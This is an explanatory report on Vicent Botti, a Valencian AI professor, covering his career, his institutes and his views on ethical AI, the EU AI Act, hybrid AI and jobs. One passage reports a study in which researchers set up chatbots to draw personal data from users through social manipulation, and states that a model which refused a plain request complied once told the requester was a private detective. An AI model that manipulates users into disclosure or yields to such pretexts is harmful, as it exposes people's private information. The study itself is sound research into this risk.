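# Vicent Botti's public commentary on AI ethics, risks and regulation

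## Who Vicent Botti is and where he speaks about AI

Vicent Botti (also Vicente Botti, in full Vicente Juan Botti Navarro) is a professor of computer science at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), in eastern Spain. He directs the university's AI institute, VRAIN, and a regional graduate school and research network, ValgrAI. He comments publicly on the ethics, risks and regulation of AI, mostly in Spanish and Valencian, and mostly to newspaper readers, employers, town halls and students in his own region. He has argued that ethical AI must show in results, that developers should follow the path set by European law, that AI's near future lies in combining neural networks with explicit reasoning, and that people who do not use AI will be replaced by people who do.

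### Career and research

Botti is a *catedrático*, the highest academic rank in a Spanish university. At the UPV he has also been vice-rector for information and communication technology and has run several departments and schools. In a press note of 9 May 2025, VRAIN (2025) credited him with more than 450 international publications, most of them conference papers, with 160 articles in high-impact journals; more than 98 competitively funded projects, 50 of which he led; 21 technology transfer contracts; and more than 24 supervised doctoral theses.

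Those figures come from his own institute and measure volume more than influence. Bodies outside the UPV have also honoured him. The Spanish AI association AEPIA recognised his scientific career in 2005, and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence made him a fellow in 2017. In 2018 he won the José García Santesmases national computing prize. Spain's scientific society for computing awarded it, according to DES's *Vicente Botti*, a speaker profile for a technology fair in Málaga.

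His research covers manufacturing systems, programs that must react within a time limit, and affective computing, the study of machines that detect or imitate emotion. Its main subject is multi-agent systems, in which several programs act on their own and coordinate or negotiate with one another. One example is a master's project by Jordi Cantavella Ferrero, which won a ValgrAI prize in December 2026. Someone asks a question about the city of València in ordinary language, and several specialised agents search, analyse and pool information on transport, the environment, maps and public services. The person gets one answer without having to visit each platform. According to VRAIN (2026), the system was more accurate, flexible and efficient than traditional methods.

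In that example every agent works for the same user. Coordination is harder when the agents have different owners, as when one program buys parts for a factory and another sells them for a supplier. The two programs need a shared vocabulary, a way to make offers and counter-offers, a way to give reasons for their positions, rules on what each may agree to, and a basis for trusting the other to deliver. Methods that provide these are called agreement technologies, Botti's other main specialism. His field was therefore studying how to make programs respect rules well before chatbots drew public attention to the question.

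Much of the early work on agents drew on symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, logic and stored facts. If such a program has the rule that vans over 3.5 tonnes may not enter the old town, and the fact that a certain van weighs four tonnes, it will conclude that the van may not enter. It can also show the steps that led to this conclusion. However, someone has to write the rules, and the program can't handle cases they don't cover.

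The systems that most people now call AI work differently. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Generative chatbots run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network (a program with a huge number of adjustable values, which are tuned on examples) trained on large amounts of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment and adding it to the text so far. Because nobody writes rules for it, it can handle almost any subject, but there is also no list of rules that a person could inspect to find out why it gave a particular answer.

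### VRAIN and ValgrAI

The Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN) had more than 178 researchers in eight groups in June 2024, according to a brochure of its work (VRAIN, 2024). VRAIN's *Newsletter mayo 2025* (2025) puts its competitive funding for 2020 to 2024 at more than 15.8 million euros. Many of its projects are applied and local. One team built a system to detect toxic language and tried it on ten sessions of the Valencian parliament. Another set out to reconstruct the 80,000 photographs worst damaged in the region's floods of October 2024.

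ValgrAI is a foundation with a wider membership and a narrower purpose, which it describes as promoting and developing postgraduate education, research and cooperation in AI. Its prizes in December 2026 went to graduates of five Valencian universities. The Málaga fair's profile lists Botti as ValgrAI's scientific director, but VRAIN was still calling him director general on 3 December 2026, the title he is usually given at public events.

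During a visit by a Chilean university delegation in spring 2025, VRAIN said it offered 35 AI services and more than 24 pieces of its own software. ValgrAI offers research and development services and tailored training. Botti runs both bodies and urges companies to adopt AI, so a company that took his advice could well turn to one of them. He may still be right, and 21 transfer contracts suggest that he knows how firms use the technology, but his connection to these services is a reason to look for support for his advice outside VRAIN. It is unclear how much companies pay for the services, since the 15.8 million euros is competitive funding.

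### Where he has spoken

Botti's views on AI have to be pieced together from signed texts, quotations he gave to journalists or press officers, and notes published by his own institutes. These sources are not equally good evidence.

Botti's signed texts are the best evidence of his views, because a signature means that he accepts the wording as his, whoever drafted it, and that he had time to change it. Two are available. One is the foreword to the June 2024 brochure, which VRAIN (2024) also issued in Valencian. The foreword deals with the use and development of AI and mentions the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Because it introduces a catalogue of what VRAIN can do, one would expect it to be confident about the benefits of AI and not to raise doubts. The other text is an opinion article on ethical AI in the regional daily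 *Levante-EMV* of 18 March 2025, in which Botti was writing for the general public and presenting only an argument. VRAIN's newsletter summarised that argument in two sentences, which are a fair guide to his thesis but not to his reasons, examples or concessions.

The closest thing to an interview, where someone else might raise subjects that Botti does not, is a set of direct quotations in Revista Nuve's *Investigadores que dejan huella en la sociedad, Vicent Botti*. The piece is credited to Luis Zurano Conches, a journalist in the UPV's own communication department. In the quotations, Botti talks about robots that assist people and therefore have to perceive emotions and show affection, about AI in industry, and about jobs. The quotations are hard to date. The piece celebrates a 2025 award and opens by calling him director of VRAIN, but the passage with the quotations calls him director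 of GTI-IA, one of VRAIN's research groups. The UPV most likely reused an older text, so the quotations should not be taken as his view of today's chatbots.

Most of the remaining sources are press notes and newsletters from VRAIN and ValgrAI. They are dependable on dates, places and general topics, because an institute has little reason to misreport its own director's schedule. Their accounts of his opinions need more care, because a press officer chose what to report, usually paraphrased it, and had no reason to include objections from the audience. For example, VRAIN's July 2025 newsletter reported that the seventh meeting of ValgrAI's joint research unit had reaffirmed the organisation's commitment to AI centred on people, with real effects in cybersecurity, linguistic inclusion, culture and mobility, and attributed this explanation to Botti. He surely endorsed the message, but one cannot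 tell whether "centred on people" was his phrase or the organisation's, or what he would rule out under it. Similar caution applies to his talk at an event of the business outlet *Economía Digital* in September 2025, where, according to VRAIN's summary, he placed AI's immediate future in hybrid or neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

Other organisations' programmes and reports add little about his views but show who invites him. CEV's *Bit de innovacion*, the programme of a Valencian employers' event on AI for small firms, lists him as a speaker alongside ValgrAI's managing director and its academic coordinator. The event covered automating routine tasks and connecting a language model to a company's documents, so that the program retrieves relevant passages and writes its answer from them. Diari València's *Torrent Hosts Conference on Artificial Intelligence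 for Public Administration* places him at the opening ceremony with the mayor and two senior officials of the regional government. That conference covered municipal services, recovery after the floods and predicting climate emergencies.

In order of date, as far as the dates are known, the statements and appearances are these:

| Date | Outlet or occasion | Language of the source | Subject | Kind of source |
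|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably the oldest | UPV press text in Revista Nuve | Spanish | Robots, industry, jobs | Direct quotations |
| 15 November, probably 2023 | Employers' event, València (CEV) | Spanish | AI for small firms | Programme |
| June 2024 | Foreword to VRAIN brochure | Spanish and Valencian | Using and developing AI | Signed text |
| After the October 2024 floods | Conference in Torrent (Diari València) | English | AI in public administration | News report |
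| 18 March 2025 | Opinion article, *Levante-EMV* | Spanish | Ethical AI | Signed text, with a summary by VRAIN |
| May 2025 | Premio Magno award, València (VRAIN) | Spanish | His own career | Press note with quotations |
| July 2025 (newsletter) | Meeting of ValgrAI's joint research unit (VRAIN) | Spanish | People-centred, inclusive AI | Institute's summary |
| September 2025 | *Economía Digital* event, Las Naves, València (VRAIN) | Spanish | Hybrid AI | Institute's summary |
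| 9–11 June 2026 | Technology fair, Málaga (DES) | English | No topic given | Speaker profile |
| 2 December 2026 | ValgrAI awards, Elche (VRAIN) | Spanish | Prizes for graduates and researchers | Press note |

Botti's other appearances include a legal seminar in 2023 and a talk with the philosopher Adela Cortina, both of which bear on how ethical principles are turned into practice and law. ValgrAI (2026) billed the Elche ceremony as an occasion to reflect on trustworthy, responsible and transparent AI, but attending it is not evidence of a particular view.

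Other people's statements are easily mistaken for Botti's. In September 2026 the Valencian public broadcaster À Punt ran a story under the headline that a UPV expert found it too alarmist to think AI could wipe out humanity before 2030 (*Un expert de la UPV considera massa alarmista que la IA puga*, 2026). The expert is Javier Palanca, a UPV professor who directs its computing museum, so the story is not evidence of what Botti thinks about extinction. Palanca was responding to Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from an AI company over the danger, and was less dismissive than the headline suggests. He called Coxon "a bit alarmist" but said that researchers were worried and that nobody could know where a system that improved itself beyond human ability would end up.

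"IA para la Salud" ("AI for Health"), an opinion piece in the newspaper *Valencia Plaza*, calls for similar caution. VRAIN publicised it in the same newsletter as Botti's *Economía Digital* talk but named no author, so this report does not include it among his texts. The 2025 newsletters also carried two warnings from VRAIN research. One was about malicious chatbots that get people to reveal personal data, and the other, from a study with the University of Cambridge, was about language models that become overcautious because they ignore context. VRAIN presented both as its researchers' findings and included no comment from its director.

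## Turning ethical principles and human values into practice and law

Botti published the opinion article "IA ética, una brecha entre la retórica y la acción" ("Ethical AI, a gap between rhetoric and action") in *Levante-EMV* on 18 March 2025. According to VRAIN's summary, he argues that responsible AI, meaning AI built and used under ethical principles, must stop being just a label and become a call to action and a commitment to ethical principles, with tangible results.

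The gap is therefore between what organisations say about their AI and what they do. The summary does not identify who is to blame, and AI companies, the firms that buy from them, governments and universities are all possible. The article's web address contains the names of the philosopher Adela Cortina and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, so Botti probably mentioned both, but how he used them is unknown.

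Botti's thesis calls for commitment, action and results, and an institution can deliver the first two without the third. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks patients by urgency, then publishes a list of principles, trains its staff and appoints an ethics committee. Patients who speak little Spanish may still wait longer than others who are equally ill. Judged by results, the hospital would have failed, however sincere it was. Judging by results makes Botti's standard stricter than most ethical codes, and easier to check if someone has decided beforehand which results matter.

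The standard applies to his own institute too. In his foreword to VRAIN's June 2024 brochure, *Oferta Tecnológica*, Botti wrote that the institute's software and services aim to bring companies and the public AI that is ethical, explainable and free of bias. Several entries in the brochure cite competition results as evidence of quality. A program that detects irony in Spanish tweets came first in a 2019 contest, and its English counterpart came second in 2018. These results measure accuracy, and a program that does well in such a contest can still misread one group's irony more often than another's.

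One of the patents in the brochure comes closer to what he asks for. It covers an electronic voting system that splits each vote into fragments. A single fragment reveals nothing, and only someone who holds all of them can reconstruct the vote. Voters can also check the count without exposing anyone's choice. The designers have turned privacy into a property that mathematicians can try to disprove, which is harder to do with most ethical values.

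In December 2026 Botti moderated a round table at the ValgrAI awards on whether we really know how to evaluate AI. Its title began "Más allá del benchmark" ("Beyond the benchmark"), according to Ruvid's *Premiados diez talentos que están construyendo el futuro de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). A benchmark is a standard test that developers use to compare systems. The panel included César Ferri, a VRAIN researcher, and Javier Plaza, a professor of civil law. Botti's article depends on the answer being yes, because nobody can tell whether an AI system's ethical results are real without evaluating the system properly.

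### The conversation with Adela Cortina

Botti held a public conversation on ethics and AI with Adela Cortina, a moral philosopher from València who writes about AI for the general public. Domínguez Samper (2022) listed it on VRAIN's website on 4 January 2022, but it probably took place earlier. All six items on the page have that date, and one concerns a tool for controlling crowds and tracing COVID-19 at Valencian universities, so it looks as if someone uploaded a batch of older news. Either way, the conversation cannot be a comment on ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

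The listing contains only a title, so it doesn't show what either of them argued. Elsewhere, Cortina (2026) describes three attitudes that have accompanied AI since the field began seventy years ago. Catastrophists think AI is the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity, enthusiasts promise a paradise without death, illness or even ageing, and the prudent call for a local and global ethics. She adds that the big technology companies take care to keep the public interested by announcing one astonishing innovation after another.

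Calling for ethics doesn't by itself make someone prudent, however, since enthusiasts and fearful people alike say they want ethical AI. In *Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial*, Cortina asks whether they are talking about ethics or ideology. According to the publisher's summary, she suspects that people are passing off non-science as science to attract investment or to win a contest for world power. She also fears that strategic reason is eclipsing communicative reason, which she regards as a danger to democracy. People reason strategically when they try to get others to do what they want, and communicatively when they look for an agreement that the others could accept for good reasons.

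Botti and Cortina both distrust talk of ethical AI, but they would not always object to the same things. If a bank set a fairness target for loans, met it and published the figures, it would appear to have closed Botti's gap between rhetoric and action. Cortina could still ask who chose the target and whether the customers the bank turned down had any say in it.

### How a value becomes a test

Researchers in value-aware AI try to build values into the programs themselves. Botti did not write the papers discussed here, but much of this research comes from his field, multi-agent systems. *Awareness in robotics*, a 2024 overview of several European projects, defines a value-aware system as one that represents the values and norms relevant to a situation and uses that representation to make or recommend decisions and to justify them. Its examples of norms, or rules of conduct, are the community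 rules of social media and the protocols that hospital doctors follow in end-of-life decisions.

*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) divides the engineering into three tasks: learning human values and representing them formally, keeping single agents and whole multiagent systems in line with those values, and explaining behaviour in terms of them. Value awareness goes beyond alignment because it includes explanation. A route planner that never sends heavy vans through the old town may be in line with the residents' wish for clean air. But if it has no representation of clean air, it can't give clean air as the reason for its routes, or weigh clean air against a shopkeeper's need for deliveries when asked.

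*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) expresses this mathematically. It describes a world as a triple $(S, A, T)$, where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of actions and $T$ the transitions between states. A norm is a logical formula that specifies when an agent may or may not perform an action, and what holds afterwards. Applying a set of norms $N$ changes the transitions and produces a "normative world" $(S, A, N, T_N)$. The paper assesses how well a norm fits a value by examining the paths through that world, which are the sequences of states that can still occur.

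In the van example, the rule removes the transition from "heavy van at the gate" to "heavy van in the square". The remaining paths are better for clean air and may be worse for the shopkeeper's livelihood. The paper measures how much more one norm aligns with a given value than another does. The calculation can also cover a set of values, but then someone has to decide how much each one counts.

An invented example of a simpler test shows where the difficulties lie. A program screens job applications and accepts 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The employer says it values equal treatment and has turned this into a rule that the two acceptance rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The gap is 15 points, so the program fails. If it still accepts 60 men, it must accept at least 55 women to pass.

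This is the kind of tangible result Botti wants, and it is worth more than a declaration against discrimination. But the program would also pass if it accepted ten fewer men and no more women, leaving 50 men and 45 women.

The rule also ignores who was qualified. Suppose that 60 of the men and 45 of the women met the requirements for the job, and that the program picked exactly those people. It made no mistakes about anyone and it still fails. Now suppose that 60 people in each group were qualified, and that everyone the program accepted was among them. Then it wrongly rejected 15 women and no men. The acceptance rates are the same in both cases, and so is the verdict, although most people would call only the second program unfair. (Some would object to the first as well, if women had had less chance to acquire the qualifications.)

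Chance can also produce a gap. If a program ignored sex and gave every applicant the same 52.5% chance of acceptance, the acceptance rates for 100 men and 100 women would still differ by more than 5 points about four times in ten. A gap of 15 points or more would occur only about once in 25 times, so the program in the example does look suspect. A program that exceeded the limit by a point or two would not, at least on a single batch of this size.

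The employer's 5-point limit is also arbitrary. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that one group's acceptance rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. A program that accepted 60% of men and 48% of women would just satisfy that rule but exceed the employer's limit by 7 points. Botti's promise in his foreword of AI that is "free of bias" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies a measure, a threshold and the groups to compare.

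In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes whether developers have built a value into the system correctly, while validation establishes whether the system's decisions agree with human values or a society's principles. In the screening case, an engineer can verify that the software calculates the gap correctly and raises an alarm above 5 points. Whether equal treatment requires that threshold is a question of validation, which checking the code cannot settle.

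They also doubt that a value has one fixed meaning that engineers could look up. Someone may defend a polluting factory because it brings jobs and prosperity to the community, while a neighbour appeals to the same value to oppose it because pollution harms the community. Values also change over time, so a definition that works today may be out of date in ten years. Tzeng and Dignum regard how to combine the values of people who disagree as a question of social choice, which an optimisation program cannot answer alone.

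They propose treating the whole matter as a multi-agent problem. In their example, city planners, developers, campaign groups and residents want different things from a land-use plan. Each side states its values and needs, they negotiate, and the planner revises the plan. They argue that AI systems should be able to model such exchanges and help resolve the conflicts. This is close to agreement technologies, Botti's specialism, so if value-aware AI works, his field will have supplied a good part of it. However, negotiation only helps those who take part, and someone has to choose the participants. Tzeng and Dignum leave open whose values should come first and who should decide.

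Sometimes there is a measurement but no target to judge it against. The newsletter that carried the summary of Botti's article also reported that women make up 31.43% of VRAIN's AI researchers, according to the institute's internal data. VRAIN deserves credit for publishing the figure, but whether it is a good result depends on the comparison, such as the share of women among computer science graduates or an even split.

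### The path set by the AI Act

Botti spoke about legal regulation at an online legal seminar on 19 July 2023, when the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. The poster, Seminario Neurojurídico's *La inteligencia artificial* (2023), lists his topic as the question of what we should regulate by law, but does not include his answer.

By June 2024, Botti could point to a specific text, the EU's AI law. In the foreword to VRAIN's catalogue, he distinguishes between people's use of AI and the work of professionals and researchers innovating in the field. He writes that this work must follow the path of ethics, reliability and the removal of bias set out in the law.

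The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. Its main levels, with the starting dates in the text of 2024, are these:

| Level | Examples | Main consequence | Start date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams; AI in medical devices | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | 2 August 2026 for listed uses; 2 August 2027 for AI in products already under EU safety law |
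| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to know that they are dealing with AI or with artificial content | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost no specific duties | None |

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. From August 2025, the 2024 text required their developers to provide technical documentation and a summary of the training material, with further duties for the most powerful models.

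In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The high-risk dates in the table show the original plan, so a company would have to check them against later amendments to know which duties apply in December 2026.

Botti writes of removing bias, which in some respects goes further than the Act. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. The screening program from the example would be a high-risk system because it selects job applicants, but the Act does not set a 5-point limit or any other figure for it. The employer, the bodies that write technical standards and the courts that apply discrimination law would have to work one out.

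He also includes researchers, whereas the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. For much of the work in a university institute, "must" can therefore only be an ethical demand. The demand is reasonable, since a prototype may soon become a product.

The Act is somewhat awkward for Botti because it restricts some uses of affective computing, one of his research areas. A program that infers from employees' faces whether they are bored or angry is now banned unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. A care robot that perceives a patient's distress may be lawful, but emotion recognition outside the banned settings is generally a high-risk use. By endorsing the Act, Botti accepts limits on a technology he has helped to develop.

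Many of the Act's duties concern procedure, such as keeping records, assessing risks and letting a human supervise. A company could have every document in order and still run a program that treats people badly. It would then fail by the standard of the March 2025 article, even if it had followed the path in the foreword. The two are compatible if one takes the law as a minimum and results as the real test. That is a sensible view and probably Botti's, though neither the foreword nor the summary of the article spells it out.

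### Is the law aimed at the right thing?

Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, objects that the Act regulates products and not human relations. Much of the Act does resemble product safety law, since the developer of a high-risk system has to show that it meets certain requirements before selling it, as a lift manufacturer does. But a lift does the same thing for everyone, whereas an employer can use accurate, well-documented shift-allocation software to wear down a member of staff who complains. Inspecting the software would not reveal the fault, which lies in the relation between employer and employee.

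The objection is only partly right about the Act, which does include some rules about relations, though they are less extensive than the duties on developers. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and people can in some cases demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. Member states may also give workers stronger protection.

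The objection applies more strongly to Botti's sentence. He distinguishes using AI from developing it, and mentions the path set by the law only in connection with development. But the Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, including the firms and town halls that VRAIN's brochure addresses. A small company that read only the foreword might conclude that only its supplier had to comply with the law.

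The opposite complaint is that Europe has regulated too much. Alameda Castillo (2026), in *Innovación y protección en la difícil senda regulatoria de la IA*, reports that the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said after a meeting of finance ministers in Dublin that the Union did not want to be left behind in deploying AI, which it uses less than the United States does. This gap in adoption doesn't show that regulation caused it, since European firms also differ from American ones in their access to capital and the size of their home market.

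The legal scholar Pompeu Casanovas rejects the choice between regulation and innovation as a false one. There are good reasons to agree. Public bodies might pay for the anonymity that VRAIN's voting patent offers partly because the law requires secret ballots. Companies in countries without an AI Act also still face rules. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic learned of this limit only after it had copied the books, whereas a statute can let developers know the limits in advance.

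However, the argument shows only that regulation and innovation can go together, not that any particular duty is worth its cost. Preparing the documentation for a high-risk system takes about as much work for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, so the burden is heaviest for the small firms that Botti urges to adopt AI. Someone who fully accepts Casanovas's point could still want the Commission's delay, or lighter paperwork for small suppliers.

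Botti is not known to have said whether Europe regulates too much. In his foreword to the brochure, he offers AI services to companies and endorses the Act on the same page, which puts him closer to Casanovas than to those who want fewer rules. But the EU partly funded the brochure, so it was an unlikely place for him to criticize an EU law.

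## Generative AI: its limits, its risks and its effect on jobs

In September 2025 Botti told a business audience in València that AI's most immediate future lies in hybrid or neurosymbolic AI. He spoke at Las Naves, the city's innovation centre, during an *Economía Digital* event called "Innovación con acento valenciano: IA al servicio de la empresa" ("Innovation with a Valencian accent: AI at the service of business"). VRAIN reported the forecast in one sentence of its newsletter, without giving his reasons or defining "hybrid". Depending on what he meant by the word, the forecast was either bold or nearly certain to come true.

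### How the two parts work together

Without external tools, a language model does arithmetic the same way it writes sentences, by predicting likely text. The results are often right, but the method does not guarantee that they are.

Suppose a tile merchant's van weighs 2.8 tonnes empty, and vans over 3.5 tonnes may not enter the old town. A customer emails to ask for forty boxes to be delivered to the old town's main square on Thursday. In a hybrid system, the language model reads the email and fills in a form: 40 boxes, main square, Thursday. A symbolic program then looks up the weight of a box, 25 kilos, and calculates that the load weighs a tonne and the loaded van 3.8 tonnes. It applies the rule and rejects the delivery as a single load. It then tries smaller loads and finds that the van can take at most 28 boxes into the square. The language model uses these results to write a polite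 reply offering two trips.

The task needed the language model to read the email and the symbolic program to guarantee the arithmetic. The merchant can also see which rule led to the refusal, which fits the promise of explainable AI in Botti's foreword to the 2024 brochure. If the town lowers its limit to 3 tonnes, someone changes one number in the program, whereas a single fact is hard to find and correct among the values of a neural network.

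The arrangement can fail when the language model passes information to the symbolic program. If the language model reads "forty" as "fourteen", the symbolic program will reason correctly from the wrong number, calculate a total of 3.15 tonnes and let the van in when it shouldn't.

The computer scientist Vaishak Belle describes the same division of labour in *Beyond Large Language Models*. A language model that can run code can calculate mathematical relationships and check the output instead of guessing. He adds that this does not completely eliminate hallucination, the tendency of language models to present falsehoods as fact.

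His main examples are AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two Google DeepMind systems for proving mathematical theorems. Each point in a proof has so many possible next steps that a symbolic program would never finish trying them all, and a neural network that wrote the proof alone might leave a gap in it. In these systems, the neural part picks promising directions and the symbolic part enforces the logic. Belle points out that this works because competition mathematics has definite rules and solutions that a program can verify. A merchant deciding whether a customer's complaint is justified has no such program.

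One subject at the employers' event where Botti was a listed speaker was connecting a language model to a company's documents. Belle places this technique somewhere between a language model alone and hybrid AI as he defines it. The model's answers are better grounded because it works from retrieved text, but it still relies on statistical correlations and gains no symbolic reasoning.

### Has the forecast come true?

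A hybrid system can be defined broadly as any language model that uses symbolic tools, such as code or a proof checker, or narrowly as one with symbolic reasoning built into the model itself.

One way to build a rule into a neural network is to turn it into a penalty during training. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a van and gives a probability of 0.9 that the van is over the limit and a probability of 0.8 that it may enter. If one treats the two as independent, the network gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to a combination that the rule forbids. Training then adjusts the network's values to lower that number. The trained model has a strong tendency to follow the rule, but no guarantee of doing so. Other designs put a logic program inside the network's calculations, so that every answer has to pass through it.

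The choice between the two senses matters a lot in a hypothetical case where a language model finds a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades. Someone translates it into a formal language, and a proof checker accepts it.

A proof checker is a symbolic program that accepts each line of a proof only if it follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. The proof therefore counts as hybrid work in the wide sense, because a neural model and a symbolic program establish the result together. It counts in the narrow sense only if the model that found it has symbolic reasoning built in. It is a weaker case than AlphaProof, which needs its symbolic part during the search, because here the checker verifies a version of an argument that the model has already found. Without the checker, the proof would still exist, but mathematicians would have more work to do before they trusted it.

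In the wide sense, Botti's forecast was right, but it was a safe one because it had already begun to come true when he spoke. ChatGPT has been able to run Python code since 2023, and DeepMind presented AlphaProof in 2024. In the narrow sense, the forecast has not come true among the strongest models. As far as their developers have disclosed, these are still large neural networks that use external symbolic tools. "Most immediate" sets no deadline, but an audience of business people is unlikely to have taken it to mean the 2030s.

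Someone could defend the narrow forecast by pointing to training, in which developers use a program to check models' attempts at mathematical problems and programming tasks, then reinforce whatever worked. Symbolic programs have therefore shaped how neural models reason, even if none is running when the model answers. That is a fair point, although few people would call the finished model neurosymbolic because of it.

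It is unclear which sense Botti meant. His background in agents that follow explicit rules suggests the narrow one, but the wide one was more useful to his audience, because a firm that wants correct invoices doesn't care whether the calculator is part of the model or a separate tool.

People who expect a hybrid future usually think that neural networks will not get much further alone. *El futuro híbrido de la inteligencia artificial*, a Telos article from when ChatGPT was a recent success, warned that AI might hit a ceiling unless developers combined machine learning with other approaches, such as symbolic AI. Belle thinks it plausible that language models will take over routine writing without advancing towards genuine reasoning or creativity. Strong evidence against that came in July 2025, when Google DeepMind announced that a version of its language model Gemini had solved five of the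 six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The better argument for hybrid AI is now reliability. A model that can solve Olympiad problems may still misread an email, and people need a way to trust work they cannot easily check.

### Agents and hype

Botti raised the question of hype in his chapter "Agentic AI y Multiagentic: ¿Estamos reinventando la rueda?" ("Agentic AI and multiagentic: are we reinventing the wheel?"), published in Funcas' *Ingeniería de la IA responsable* (2026), a book on the engineering of responsible AI. "Agentic AI" is the industry's current name for systems, mostly built on language models, that pursue a goal over many steps and use other programs along the way. The title does not commit him to an answer, but the question is an obvious one for him because he worked on multi-agent systems long before the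 industry adopted the term.

A firm that sets up one agent to buy parts and another to watch the budget runs into the problems that agreement technologies, Botti's specialism, were meant to solve. In its 2024 brochure, VRAIN offers a platform called SPADE, on which agents written in Python exchange instant messages with one another and with people. There is a good case that a company wastes money if it builds all this again from scratch.

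However, older agents could generally understand only messages in a format their designers had fixed beforehand. Two language models can negotiate terms in ordinary language, even if their owners have never been in touch. This removes part of the old problem but creates a new one, because ordinary language is ambiguous. If one agent writes that it will deliver "early next week", the other may plan for Monday and get the parts on Wednesday. The older research on commitments and trust is useful here, and it may need adapting more than reinventing.

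Botti's own writing shows some enthusiasm. In the foreword to the brochure, he writes that companies, society and professionals are advancing towards benefits "nunca antes imaginados" (never before imagined), though such language is fairly normal for a catalogue.

### Risks

A company or a public body can do something about the risks that Botti brings up himself. In the foreword he evidently has unreliable and biased systems in mind, and in the *Levante-EMV* article the danger is that responsible AI remains only a label. He also warns that those who do not adopt AI will lose out to those who do.

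Botti is not known to have commented on loss of control over AI or on human extinction, but this does not mean he dismisses these risks. Javier Palanca, the UPV colleague who called a warning of extinction "a bit alarmist", also told À Punt that AI research began in universities but is now mainly in the hands of private companies, which do not explain in detail what they are developing. This lack of detail makes it harder to judge ethical AI by its results, as Botti wants to do, because outsiders need to know something about a system to test it properly.

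VRAIN, Botti's institute, has studied one risk by experiment, which is that chatbots can be set up to extract personal data. Botti was not among the researchers, so the findings are VRAIN's work and not his opinion. UPV's *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025) presents the study, which José Such of VRAIN carried out with a colleague there and two researchers from King's College London. They placed themselves between the chat window and the language model, and instructed the model to draw out personal information using various strategies. They then compared these malicious chatbots with benign ones in a randomised controlled trial with 502 participants.

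The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information. In a randomised trial, chance decides who talks to which chatbot, so talkative and reserved people should be spread fairly evenly across the groups. This makes the chatbots' behaviour the most likely cause of the difference. In such a trial, "significantly" normally means that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the difference, which may be large or small.

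With some strategies, participants noticed that the chatbot was asking strange questions. When it exploited the social side of conversation, they noticed nothing, followed the conversation naturally and could end up revealing very sensitive information. A warning to look out for odd questions would therefore protect people from the more obvious strategies but do little against the social ones.

Setting up this kind of chatbot took very little skill. The instructions are in ordinary language, so nobody has to know how to program. According to Such, a model simply told to ask users for personal data will refuse and say this isn't right, but it will comply if the person giving the instructions claims to be a private detective who needs the data for a case.

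Such concludes that a human makes the AI behave maliciously, and that the AI doesn't decide to do so. This was true of the experiment by design, because the researchers wrote the malicious instructions themselves. An experiment like this can't show whether a model would manipulate people without being told to. It does show that the models' internal safeguards were easy to bypass with written instructions.

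A hybrid system would only partly help. A symbolic filter could stop a chatbot from asking for an identity card number, because a rule can describe that question. It would be much harder to write a rule against a friendly chat that gradually leads someone to mention an illness. The firms that Botti urges to adopt AI should consider this before they buy a customer chatbot from a supplier they do not know.

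### Will people who use AI replace those who do not?

Botti ends his foreword to the 2024 brochure by saying that AI will not replace people, but that those who implement it will replace the people, companies and professionals who do not use it. He calls the first part "lo verdaderamente cierto" (what is truly certain). Similar sayings were common in business talks by 2024. The brochure is a catalogue of AI services, so the claim also works as a sales argument, though that does not make it false.

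The claim combines a reassurance with a warning, but the reassurance is doubtful. For example, a firm might have ten people who each make 10 units a week, for a total of 100. They all learn to use AI, and each person's output rises by 30%, to 13 units. If customers still want 100 units, the firm needs only about eight people (100 ÷ 13 = 7.7), so two could lose their jobs even though everyone adopted AI. If customers want 130 units, the firm still needs all ten.

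In general, if output per person grows by a share $g$ and demand by a share $d$, the number of people needed changes from $N$ to

$$N \times \frac{1+d}{1+g}.$$

The number of jobs stays the same only when demand grows as fast as output per person. If demand grew by 15%, the firm in the example would need about nine people.

Demand may grow because AI makes the product cheaper, but it would have to grow a lot. At the same wages, the labour cost of each unit falls by 23%. If wages make up half the price and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by about 12%, and customers would have to respond by buying 30% more.

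The effect on jobs depends on the trade. The brochure includes software that makes transcribing, subtitling and translating video quicker and easier, and an editor for correcting automatic subtitles by hand. VRAIN offers such tools to television stations, universities, town halls and parliaments, among others. A town hall that never subtitled its meetings may start to do so once it is cheap, and someone will have to correct the subtitles. A television station that already subtitles all its programmes will probably need fewer people.

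Botti's warning is more convincing. Suppose two firms like the one in the example together sell 200 units, and customers want no more than that. If the first adopts AI, lowers its price and sells 130, the second sells only 70 and needs seven people instead of ten. Three of its employees lose their jobs because a rival used AI and their employer did not, as Botti says.

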